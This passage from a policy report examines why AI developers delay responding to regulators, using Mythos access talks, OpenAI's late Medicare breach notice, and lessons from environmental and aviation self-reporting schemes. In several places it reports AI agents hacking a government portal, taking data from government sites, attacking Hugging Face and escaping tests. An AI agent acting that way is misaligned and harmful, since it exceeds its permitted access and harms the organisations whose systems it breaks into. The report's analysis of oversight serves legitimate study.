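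Anthropic's Mythos is the best case for taking that worry seriously. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the company repeatedly cited the potential for misuse when it limited access. Within weeks of the April launch, Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. An unnamed source later told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Nobody has publicly confirmed that suspicion, but a company could hardly ignore it when deciding who should get access next.

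Concern about leaks is a weaker explanation for holding back because about 50 companies and organisations already had Mythos while the European Commission was still asking for it. Every additional user increases the risk of a leak, and an EU agency isn't obviously a greater risk than a private firm. Anthropic could answer that the first users ran critical infrastructure and needed to repair it before attackers got similar tools. European officials also had work to do. After Anthropic offered access in May, a source told Agence Europe that a framework for secure access still had to be put in place (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

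Companies in other industries have found ways to show secrets to outsiders. In American patent cases, one side's source code stays on secured computers at its lawyers' offices. The other side can read it there but can't take a copy, and someone logs every visit. Some senior bank examiners have to wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own engineers may be free to leave for a competitor immediately, so an assessor under a strict waiting period could be the smaller risk in some respects. If a company rejects even arrangements like these, protecting secrets probably isn't its main reason.

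### Limited staff and short notice

In early May 2026 Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA to discuss Mythos. LaCasse noted that the reported reason was that the invitation had come "at short notice". On 14 July Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, answered questions from the Parliament's internal market committee, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

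We would expect that sequence if short notice was the real problem. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic had more reason to come in July, when the AI Office was 19 days from gaining its enforcement powers and members of the Parliament were asking how far Europe could rely on American models. But the company did come about ten weeks after refusing, and it sent someone who worked on the technology.

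Staff shortages are a less convincing reason for long delays. An assessment takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, who must vet the visitors and supervise their access. But much of this resembles what a company does for any new employee, and Charnock and colleagues expect the relative burden to be heavier for the assessors, because few organisations can carry out assessments. A developer that hires hundreds of engineers a year can probably handle two visitors. A start-up might struggle, and so might an evaluation group that receives invitations from several developers in the same month.

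A lack of time or staff would not explain a company's absence if it had plenty of notice, or if it found staff for a more welcome event in the same week. The evidence is mixed for the Australian Senate hearing. The invitation came late, but OpenAI had a senior executive flying to Sydney for another committee five days later.

### Conflicting government instructions

A company that operates in many countries can face conflicting demands. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). No agreement with ENISA could have satisfied that order. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, so it lost American business as well. It is unlikely to have accepted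 that loss just for an excuse to keep European officials out.

The order can't explain why the Commission had no access in the weeks before it. In May the Commission's spokesman said that it had been trying for weeks to get access to Anthropic's model, while OpenAI was already sharing a cyber model with European bodies (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). But Washington had been applying informal pressure. Hindustan Times reported that White House officials opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access. They cited security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many without slowing the government's own use. It isn't clear whether any EU body was among the 70.

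Some companies kept their access in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the industrial security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept an earlier preview of Mythos. Both are American, so this doesn't show that Anthropic could have served ENISA. It would count more against Anthropic if the company had never asked Washington for permission, or had kept refusing after receiving it. CNBC reported that Anthropic told the Commission it needed such permission.

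### Bargaining and waiting for rivals

A company has less to bargain with once it has given an outside body what that body wants, so it may hold out for narrower terms, a policy concession or a promise of confidentiality. It may also wait because the first company to disclose something bears the embarrassment alone, and its competitors can then copy whatever standard it sets.

The EU's training summaries, many of which appeared only as the date for fines approached, fit the second pattern best. Bargaining is harder to identify. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the long talks about ENISA's access left the agency limited to defensive use and without the newest version. Hard bargaining could explain those limits, but a company worried about security would have asked for them too.

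Competition can also push a company to act before its rivals. OpenAI made its offer to the Commission in the second week of May, just after Anthropic had turned down the European Parliament. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote that the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure. The timing also gave OpenAI a chance to look more helpful than Anthropic. Anthropic made its own offer later that month, after Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. The visit, OpenAI's offer and American politics may all have affected the timing, but the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish their effects.

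A company that goes first, or that stays out after its rivals have joined, would be evidence against the waiting explanation. Meta, which objected to the EU code, stayed out after OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had signed, so it evidently wasn't waiting for its rivals to join.

### A simple model of waiting

In some of these explanations, a company weighs acting now against perhaps having to act later. A small model of this choice serves only to illustrate it, and nobody has measured the model's quantities for a real developer.

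Suppose that engaging now costs a company C, in staff time, legal work and exposure, and brings it a benefit b, such as a say in how the channel will operate. If the company waits, the channel becomes binding with probability q. The company then pays C after all, plus a lateness penalty F, which could be a fine or stricter terms. If the channel never becomes binding, waiting costs nothing. Ignoring discounting, which means treating future costs as equal to present ones, the company engages now when

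C − b < q(C + F)

If C = 10, b = 2 and F = 5, engaging now costs 10 − 2 = 8. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the channel will become binding (q = 0.3), waiting costs 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 on average, so it waits. At 70%, waiting costs 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 on average, so it engages. The company switches from waiting to engaging at q = 8/15, or about 53%.

Raising the lateness penalty from 5 to 15 would lower the switching point to 8/25, or 32%. With no benefit and no penalty, going first would never save the company money, even if the law were certain to come.

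An election can quickly change a company's estimate of q. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate technology companies. When House Democrats sent OpenAI their 23 questions in August, they were in the minority and could not force an answer. From January their party will control the committees that can issue subpoenas, so a company that had put those questions aside would have good reason to reconsider them. But the election didn't make every proposed channel more likely. Some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

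The model works poorly when companies know the deadline in advance. It assumes that a company either engages now or pays the penalty later, but the makers of general-purpose AI models knew a year ahead when the AI Office would be able to fine them. A company in that position can wait until the day before and pay C without F. The average cost of waiting is then only qC, and with the same numbers the company engages early only if q is above 80%. If engaging early brings no benefit, the company has no reason to do so even when q is 100%. This plausibly explains why the training summaries were late, since it is hard to see what a developer gained by publishing one in 2025.

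The model also leaves out public duty. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's delay put the agency at risk of harm because its server stayed open to attack, and a company that considered only its own interests would have ignored that. A calculation that favours waiting may therefore explain a delay, but it can't justify one. The model also omits reputation and rivals' choices. Customers, staff and investors may punish a refusal long before any legal penalty applies. If three competitors sign, a fourth may gain less from signing because they have already settled the terms, or may find that staying out now attracts far more attention.

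Finally, C can change during the wait. A company may learn to give access more cheaply, and a government may build a secure place for testing. According to Techzine, the Commission and its research centre are developing a testing platform, due by the end of 2026. Waiting for such a platform could be sensible for both sides, provided the model isn't already in use.

### How to tell justified delay from strategic delay

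A delay is easier to justify when a real obstacle caused it and it lasted no longer than the obstacle. It is strategic when the company could have acted but expected to gain by waiting. Both can be true of the same delay, and outsiders can't know the decision-makers' motives for certain, but four kinds of evidence can narrow the possibilities.

An outside body should be able to show what it asked for, when it asked, and what deadline it set. The Commission's spokesman avoided saying whether it had formally requested Mythos in the spring, which makes it hard to blame Anthropic for that whole period. The Australian senators did send written requests, but only about a week before their hearing. A dated request also shows whether the company's reason for holding back existed when the request arrived or came up later.

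A company with a genuine reason for declining a request can usually offer something else, such as another witness, a closed session, an older model or a later date. Anthropic's request for another Senate date and OpenAI's promise to stay in contact committed neither company to much. Naming a date or a witness would have been stronger evidence of willingness, because the senators could have held the company to it. Jason Kwon's trip to Sydney was a more serious commitment. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, in The Straits Times, treated him as a senior stand-in for Altman, and he apologised on OpenAI's behalf, but before a different committee.

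If a company tells one government that something is impossible, it shouldn't be doing the same thing for another government in similar circumstances. Britain had Mythos before release and the EU didn't, but their circumstances differed. The British institute had experienced testers and a working relationship with Anthropic, while the Commission was still deciding which of its bodies should receive the model. Meta's record is harder to explain. Nick Clegg complained in 2024 about separate requirements in every country, but Meta wasn't among the five developers that later had announced agreements with the American institute, its supposed main partner. Unless there is an arrangement that neither side has announced, the number of countries can't have been the only obstacle.

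How a company behaves once an obstacle is gone should be the most telling evidence of why it held back, but obstacles rarely disappear all at once. On 30 June, Washington lifted the order it had imposed that month on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The next day the Commission said that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and that it would intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Confirmation that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 came on 10 September, 72 days after the order ended. Techzine reports that after 30 June Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations, while Fable 5 returned widely, so the 72 days don't by themselves show that Anthropic was stalling. A fair judgement would require the date on which Washington allowed Anthropic to supply ENISA, which nobody has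 published.

OpenAI's conduct in Australia supports a firmer conclusion, that the company could have told Services Australia about the Medicare breach weeks earlier than it did. Kwon blamed the delay on missing facts, the lack of a standard, and staff who had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). Shortly before the October hearing, OpenAI found that an agent had also hacked the government of New South Wales, and Kwon said it gave notice within 48 hours. Better monitoring helped it notice the second breach sooner. But Australia still had no law setting a standard for such notices, and OpenAI had decided to warn victims before it fully understood what had happened. So neither the missing standard nor the missing facts had made prompt notice impossible in August. The staff who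 handled the first breach may still have made an honest mistake about what mattered.

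## What gets companies to take part?

OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare breach but only 48 hours to report the later one in New South Wales. The public outcry over the Medicare case is the obvious explanation, but other pressures could also have made the company quicker. OpenAI was about to face a parliamentary committee, the government was working on new AI laws, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were waiting for clearance for data centres in Australia.

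In most of the AI cases, something happened that could have prompted the company to act, but there is at least one other good explanation for why it acted. The table below lists these cases.

| What the company did | Event before it | Lag | Competing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI answered British MPs' copyright questions | Letter with a deadline, 12 March 2025 | 21 days, on the last day allowed | The consultation had closed, and Google had already written its response |
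| Many developers published EU training summaries | Duty began in August 2025; fines became possible a year later | Up to a year after the duty began | Companies needed time to prepare |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with the American testing institute | Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 | At most five weeks | The new administration had reshaped the institute |
| Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos | OpenAI offered its own cyber model in May 2026 | About two weeks | Commission officials had gone to San Francisco to negotiate |
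| OpenAI agreed to let in METR and Redwood | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026 | 13 days | EU fines would become possible four days later |
| Developers answered the AI Office's safety questions | Formal letters, late August 2026 | At most 11 weeks | The summer's incidents had made silence look worse |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testified in Australia | The Medicare breach became public on 24 September 2026 | 12 days | Both were waiting for data-centre clearance |
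| SpaceX agreed to testify in New York | City officials threatened to go to court, after 5 October 2026 | Under 11 days | Four rivals had already testified |

The order of events in Australia is weak evidence of why the companies took part. OpenAI and Anthropic had a commercial reason to please the Australian government when they told the committee that they would welcome reporting rules. But both also testified in New York and London in the same fortnight, and no report mentions a comparable approval in either place. Neither company seems to have sent anyone to the Australian Senate's hearing on 1 October, although that inquiry was partly about data centres. The commercial motive may have had more effect on how friendly the witnesses were than on whether they came.

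### How the pressures compare

Among the AI cases, the evidence is best for legal deadlines backed by fines, because the EU made requests both with and without them. Some companies never answered the AI Office's informal questions about copyright, but many of them seem to have replied once it sent formal letters. Fines can also lead to delay, because companies that know in advance when fines begin can wait until then, as many seem to have done with their training summaries.

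A subpoena can get a reluctant witness to appear, but CBS News' report on SpaceX in New York suggests that a court may have to enforce it. A company can also comply while disclosing little, as California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of doing.

Public incidents can prompt companies to act within days, even companies that had no part in them. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the Australian committee that his company had been running a "lengthy, deep investigation" since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times. This is stronger evidence than timing alone because the company itself named the event, though it preferred to present the investigation as a lesson learned. The drawback is that somebody has to suffer an incident first, and the public has to hear about it.

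Competitors' decisions have a less predictable effect. Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators after Dario Amodei had done so, but Meta stayed out of the EU code when its main American competitors signed. A company may follow its competitors to look at least as responsible as they do, or it may decline because it objects to the terms or markets itself as the alternative.

Threatened legislation gives companies a reason to take part and to try to influence the result. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the Australians that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions" when their government was already drafting rules. He may have meant it, but a company that expects a law anyway also loses little by supporting it and may gain a say in the wording.

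Commercial dependence could be the strongest pressure if a government made approval for a data centre conditional on co-operation with its testers. But governments also depend on the companies. Australia would like the investment, and both companies have linked it to changes in copyright law. A government that ties oversight to investment may therefore have to give up one to get the other.

All of this evidence comes from about a dozen companies, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the pressure. Researchers who studied older industries could compare hundreds of firms, including many that didn't join a scheme, and could measure whether the firms that joined changed their conduct.

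### Joining without improving

The American chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, when its reputation was poor. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, required all its members to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in a yearly report, which its chief executive signed and no outsider had to check.

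When King and Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox took each facility's emissions from legally required reports, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared the total with the usual level for a facility of that size and type.

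Larger, better-known and more polluting companies were more likely to be members. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than other firms, by 0.045 a year on the researchers' scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. In a separate comparison, non-members cut their emissions roughly 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members sped up their cuts by less than 2 points.

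The gap in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully than others in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. It is safer to conclude that membership brought no detectable improvement than that it made companies worse. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could still point to large cuts and credit the programme.

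The nuclear industry had a similar body with better results. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry-run Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American plants. It dealt with fewer companies and had the backing of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that schemes like Responsible Care may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

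### Early and late joiners

The Climate Challenge began with a threat of legislation. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration was considering a trading system for greenhouse gas emissions, and American electric utilities wanted to show that they could make cuts voluntarily. They agreed a programme with the Department of Energy in which each company chose its own commitment for 2000. Participants had to report every year, but faced no penalty for missing their commitments and could leave at any time.

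Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two helped negotiate the rules of a voluntary agreement and signed it at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Because the companies that joined might have cut emissions anyway, the researchers first estimated from each utility's circumstances how likely it was to join early, late or never. They then tested whether those estimates predicted its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

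Early joiners cut emissions by 14.1% relative to utilities that stayed out. For early and late joiners together, the relative cut was only 1.6% and not statistically significant. The size of the early joiners' cut is doubtful, because the paper illustrates it with a utility whose emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a drop of about 70% rather than 14.1%. The finding that early joiners did better than non-participants is more reliable. The study found no significant cut among late joiners, but with only 21 of them it could easily have missed a modest one.

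Utilities that joined early had been under more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on regulatory proceedings. Other things being equal, the odds of joining early rather than staying out were about 2.8 times as high for a utility among the four biggest sellers in a state as for a smaller one, and about 2.4 times as high for members of the main trade association as for non-members. Early joiners had also invested more in pollution controls beforehand, while late joiners had invested less than the companies that never joined.

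That pattern makes late joining look like an easy way to gain respectability. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit group, put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A company could get off such a list by signing, even if it then changed nothing. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, examined the same danger in WasteWise, a waste-reduction programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite that study as another case in which late joiners did not act. If an AI regulator publicly shames the last company yet to sign a code, that company may likewise sign but change little.

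### Who confesses to a regulator

The EPA also has an Audit Policy, under which it reduces or cancels the civil fine if a company finds a violation through its own documented audit, reports it and corrects it within 60 days. FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* gives the reporting deadline as 21 days from discovery. The policy doesn't cover crimes, repeated violations or violations that threaten serious harm.

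The threat of enforcement seems to encourage companies to disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement action or if inspectors visited them often. A company that expects an inspector to find a problem has good reason to report it first. Facilities were also more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

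*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, however, finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compares all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies whose violations were discovered in other ways. But regulators often discover violations by inspecting, so the comparison group may have had unusually many inspections, which could hide a real effect.

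Companies have reported many of their own environmental violations, but the typical one was relatively minor, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). The paper compared self-reported violations with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported ones were more likely to involve a failure to report something than an actual emission. Facilities that disclosed violations also faced fewer inspections afterwards, so some may have disclosed small violations to keep inspectors from finding larger ones.

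A company may also report a minor violation because it is trying to do better. Toffel and Short (2008) asked in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* whether voluntary disclosure is a sign of effective self-policing. In the published version of their research, firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. A regulator therefore shouldn't dismiss reports of minor violations, but it should keep inspecting the companies that send them.

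The terms offered to companies also matter. Guerrero and Innes studied how laws protecting companies that audit themselves affected toxic pollution from industries in different American states between 1989 and 2003. Limited immunity and privilege, which lets a company keep an audit out of legal proceedings, both tended to reduce pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent violations.

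### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for the reports to go to NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

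A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an unsafe event. Analysts read it and may call the sender for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the people involved. They cut off the strip of the form that has the sender's name on it, stamp it as proof of the report, and return it to the sender. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

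Federal rules stop the FAA from using a report sent to NASA to punish its sender, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about the same mistake from someone else, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. This gives pilots a reason to report quickly even when they suspect that a controller has already noticed.

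People choose whether to report to the system, so the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is. NASA can learn from the reports how accidents nearly happen, but the FAA needs other data to judge whether flying is becoming safer. The same limitation would matter for AI.

### What carries over to AI developers

There are so few frontier developers that a government can quickly notice which ones aren't taking part. That should make free riding harder than it was among 1,500 chemical firms. Nuclear power also had few companies, but according to Rees, regulation limited the economic competition among them. AI developers compete hard, and any of them could lose customers by admitting a weakness. A developer can also keep a model out of a country, whereas a nuclear plant can't move abroad. A government that wants the model may therefore hesitate to punish its maker.

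The methods used to study earlier voluntary programs would be hard to apply to AI. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other companies only because American law made factories report their toxic emissions every year. No government has a comparable count of how often AI agents escape from tests, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fail for years without anyone being able to prove it. Early signatures would be a poor substitute for the missing data, because the first AI companies to join a scheme may be those that were already more careful. The utilities that joined the Climate Challenge early, for example, had already invested more in pollution controls.

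A neutral body could work as the recipient of reports if it had technical skill and no power to fine. The British AI Security Institute comes close, since it tests models without approving or rejecting them. But it is part of a government, so a developer might doubt that a report sent to it would be kept from regulators and courts.

Removing names would not solve that problem. An anonymous account of a missed altitude could come from almost any of the hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States, but an account of 1,200 agents attacking a software platform could come from only one developer. Because nobody could disguise the source of such a report, the law would have to restrict how officials could use it. Anonymity would work better for employees. An engineer who reports a faulty monitoring system, like an airline mechanic, is easier to hide among colleagues than one developer is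 among a handful.

Pilots also know that an air traffic controller or the other pilot may have seen the mistake. A developer is often the only one who knows about an incident, so it risks less by staying silent. The EPA evidence suggests that more inspections would make developers more likely to report. In AI, this would mean giving auditors or embedded evaluators access to the company's incident records.

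Aviation's lesson from the TWA crash applies almost unchanged to AI. Anthropic began its long search after the attack on Hugging Face became public. A confidential warning from another developer about an earlier, harmless escape could have prompted the same search before there was a victim.

### What would make a channel work, and what it would cost

The cheapest improvement is for the overseer and the developer each to name a contact. OpenAI's Medicare notice, for example, sat unopened in a public tip inbox for more than a day. The overseer's duty officer would have to be available at night and at weekends, and would spend much of the time on false alarms. The developer's contact should preferably have the authority to release information. A senior executive's signature is not enough by itself, since chief executives signed the Responsible Care assessments every year without measurable benefit.

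Each request or reporting duty should also have a deadline. Many companies will use all the time they get, as Google and OpenAI did with the MPs' letter, so a generous deadline will often delay the response. A very short one leads to reports that later turn out to be wrong. A government can ask for a brief warning within a day or two and a full account some weeks later, though the company then has to write twice and officials have to deal with more false alarms.

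The starting date also needs care. The EPA's 21-day period begins when a company discovers a violation, and FindLaw notes that this applies even to a facility the company has just bought. This is fair to a company that couldn't have known earlier, but it also rewards one that avoids looking. A deadline that runs from discovery therefore works properly only if companies also have a duty to monitor.

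Protected disclosure is harder to design, because a safe harbour can shield misconduct. Under a broad promise of immunity, a developer that knows its test environment is insecure could run a dangerous test anyway, report the escape the next morning and avoid any penalty. Guerrero and Innes's results suggest this risk is real. The EPA and the FAA limit it by excluding crimes and repeat offenders, and the EPA also requires the company to fix the problem. The FAA can still record that a pilot broke a rule, so a pilot who reports a violation doesn't automatically keep a clean record.

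If these exclusions end protection where serious harm begins, companies have the least reason to report the incidents that governments most want to hear about. Leniency is probably better suited to near misses. For serious incidents, a legal duty to report makes more sense, with a heavier penalty for concealing an incident than for the incident itself. Even then, companies' lawyers would probably keep each report as short as the law allowed. Protected reporting also shouldn't replace a direct warning to the victim. An anonymous entry in a database would not have helped Services Australia close the open flaw in its server.

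If a company stays silent, the regulator needs a next step that both sides know in advance. The EU has the clearest example. According to Mondaq, a formal request to the maker of a general-purpose model must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the reply is insufficient, the AI Office can use its stronger powers and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the Office, which gives it a source of information besides the developer.

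Escalation makes the relationship more hostile. Lawyers take over from engineers, and the answers become narrower. Restricting a model also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, and if a regulator threatens a restriction and then backs down, companies will find its next letter easier to ignore. A parliamentary committee with no power over a foreign company can at least publish a list of unanswered requests. This takes very few resources, but experience with the Climate Challenge suggests that some companies would send an empty reply to get off the list.

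Governments could also reward companies for going first. The Department of Energy suggested that utilities might get credit for early emission cuts if a trading system followed, which gave cleaner utilities a reason to report their efforts. An AI regulator could similarly promise fewer routine questions to developers that let evaluators in before the law requires it. In the simple model of waiting, this raises the benefit of engaging now. But the regulator may reward companies for things they were already doing, and early participants may help write rules that suit them better than later competitors. A promise of fewer questions may also lead companies to co-operate on small matters to avoid attention to large ones, a risk found among the EPA's self-reporters.

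Regulators could test some of these choices. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in August 2026. In the next round, it could give a randomly chosen half of them a named official to call, and see whether they answer sooner or more fully than the rest. With about 15 companies in each group, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance. But if there were one, the likely cause would be the named contact rather than a scandal or a pending data centre.

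## When does late participation make AI less safe?

Getting companies to answer sooner takes effort, and it improves safety only if harm could occur during the wait. OpenAI took months to give notice about the Medicare portal, and the EU waited months for Anthropic's Mythos. Officials complained about both delays, but only part of each could have left anyone less safe.

### Four conditions

A delay makes AI less safe when all of these hold:

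1. A hazard is present during the delay, such as an open flaw or a model that can break out of its test.
2. The channel could detect the hazard or reduce it.
3. No other channel is already doing the same work.
4. The information arrives too late for a decision that it could have changed.

If a developer plans to release a model in June, test results may lead to the same decision whether they arrive in April or in May. But the owner of a server with an open flaw could fix it on any day, so each day's delay in warning them can leave the server exposed for longer.

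The conditions can also be partly met. Half of two testing bodies' work may overlap, and a channel may catch some dangers but miss most others. A rough calculation can account for this.

### Putting numbers on a delay

The harm that a company could have avoided by acting on time is roughly

avoidable expected harm = daily probability of an incident × days of delay × harm per incident × share the channel would prevent

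Suppose the chance of an incident is 0.1% a day, the delay lasts 90 days, an incident does 100 units of harm, and the channel would prevent 20% of incidents. The delay then adds an expected 0.001 × 90 × 100 × 0.2 = 1.8 units of harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real developer.

Multiplying the daily chance by the number of days works well only when the chance is small. Here it gives a 9% chance of at least one incident over the whole period, while the exact chance is 8.6%.

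| Channel | Days of delay | Share it would prevent | Avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly weak | 90 | 20% | 1.8 units |
| Strong | 90 | 60% | 5.4 units |
| Ineffective | 90 | 0% | 0 |
| Ineffective, with a much longer delay | 900 | 0% | 0 |

Joining an oversight channel late does not make AI less safe if the channel is ineffective, however long the company delays. For example, if a regulator collects reports but never reads them, a late report makes AI no less safe.

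The share of incidents and the number of days are easy to get wrong. The share should include only incidents that nobody else would have prevented. If another body would have caught half of them, the share falls from 20% to 10% and the loss falls to 0.9 units. The number of days should measure how much later protection came, which may be less than how late a letter was. If an agency would have left a warning unread for a month, sending it a week earlier might have achieved nothing.

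### What Services Australia could have done

The Medicare delay lasted 84 days by the dates that Prime Minister Albanese used. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 11 August, which divides the delay into 54 days before the company knew and 30 days after. (Australian dates make the second part 29 days.)

OpenAI had nothing to report during the first 54 days, so prompt reporting could not have prevented anything. Better monitoring inside the company or better security at Services Australia might have. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the site's own code directed the statistics service to an address that required no login. Some security researchers therefore doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. The break-in that OpenAI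 described in its email was more serious, but it needed no password either, so an ordinary security review could have found the opening without OpenAI's help.

With a warning on 11 August, Services Australia could have used the 30 days after discovery to close the flaw or take the portal offline, search its logs for other intruders, and move the data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that after the breach became public, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's contents to be moved to the government's newer and better-protected data site. She could have asked a month sooner. Other agencies could also have checked their systems, because OpenAI's agents had obtained data from at least five federal and state government websites.

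It also matters whether the agent obtained any passwords or keys, because an intruder can keep using them after someone fixes the flaw. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The iTnews headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts this. If iTnews is right, Services Australia needed to change those credentials immediately, but the first notice gave it no reason to do so.

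An August warning would probably have brought the repairs forward by most of the 30 days. ANAO, the national audit office, had judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents only "partly effective", but Information Age's timeline shows that staff saw the email on a Friday afternoon and were already working on repairs the following Monday.

No other channel served the same purpose either, since the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. This part of the delay therefore meets all four conditions.

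The expected harm was probably still modest. The portal was separate from the main Medicare system and held mostly aggregate statistics, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network. If we assume a 0.1% daily chance of a second intruder, 100 units of harm per intrusion and a warning that prevents 80% of such intrusions, the 30-day reporting delay added 2.4 units of expected harm. Using all 84 days would give 6.7 units, but would wrongly attribute harm from the detection failure to late reporting.

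The daily chance may have been higher than 0.1%. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). OpenAI waited more than 70 times as long as those ten hours. But Burke's figure counts from when somebody detects a flaw, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have detected this one. Outsiders can't check whether anyone else exploited it, because the government published only the 18 recommendations of its rapid review and withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

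OpenAI's wish to check the facts first is a weaker defence because the account it eventually gave was incomplete. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Security* (2026) notes that OpenAI later acknowledged more extensive activity than it had first understood. The agency therefore waited a month for a partial account that it could have had in August.

### What ENISA could have learned before September

ENISA could have used Mythos to learn how dangerous the model is and where Europe's systems are weak. The five-month wait affected these two kinds of knowledge very differently.

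Europeans could already read a good deal about the danger, because the British institute had tested the first version of Mythos and published findings within a week of the April announcement. ENISA could have built on that work, and might have confirmed the results or caught something the British missed. But findings about the April model could only suggest what later versions, such as Mythos 5, would do.

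British tests couldn't show which European networks had vulnerabilities. Anthropic's first partners were also looking for flaws, and Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* counts about 40 of them, including Amazon, Apple and Google. Their fixes protect Europeans who use the same products, but do much less for custom software that a ministry commissioned twenty years ago. Someone would have to use the model on that software to find its flaws.

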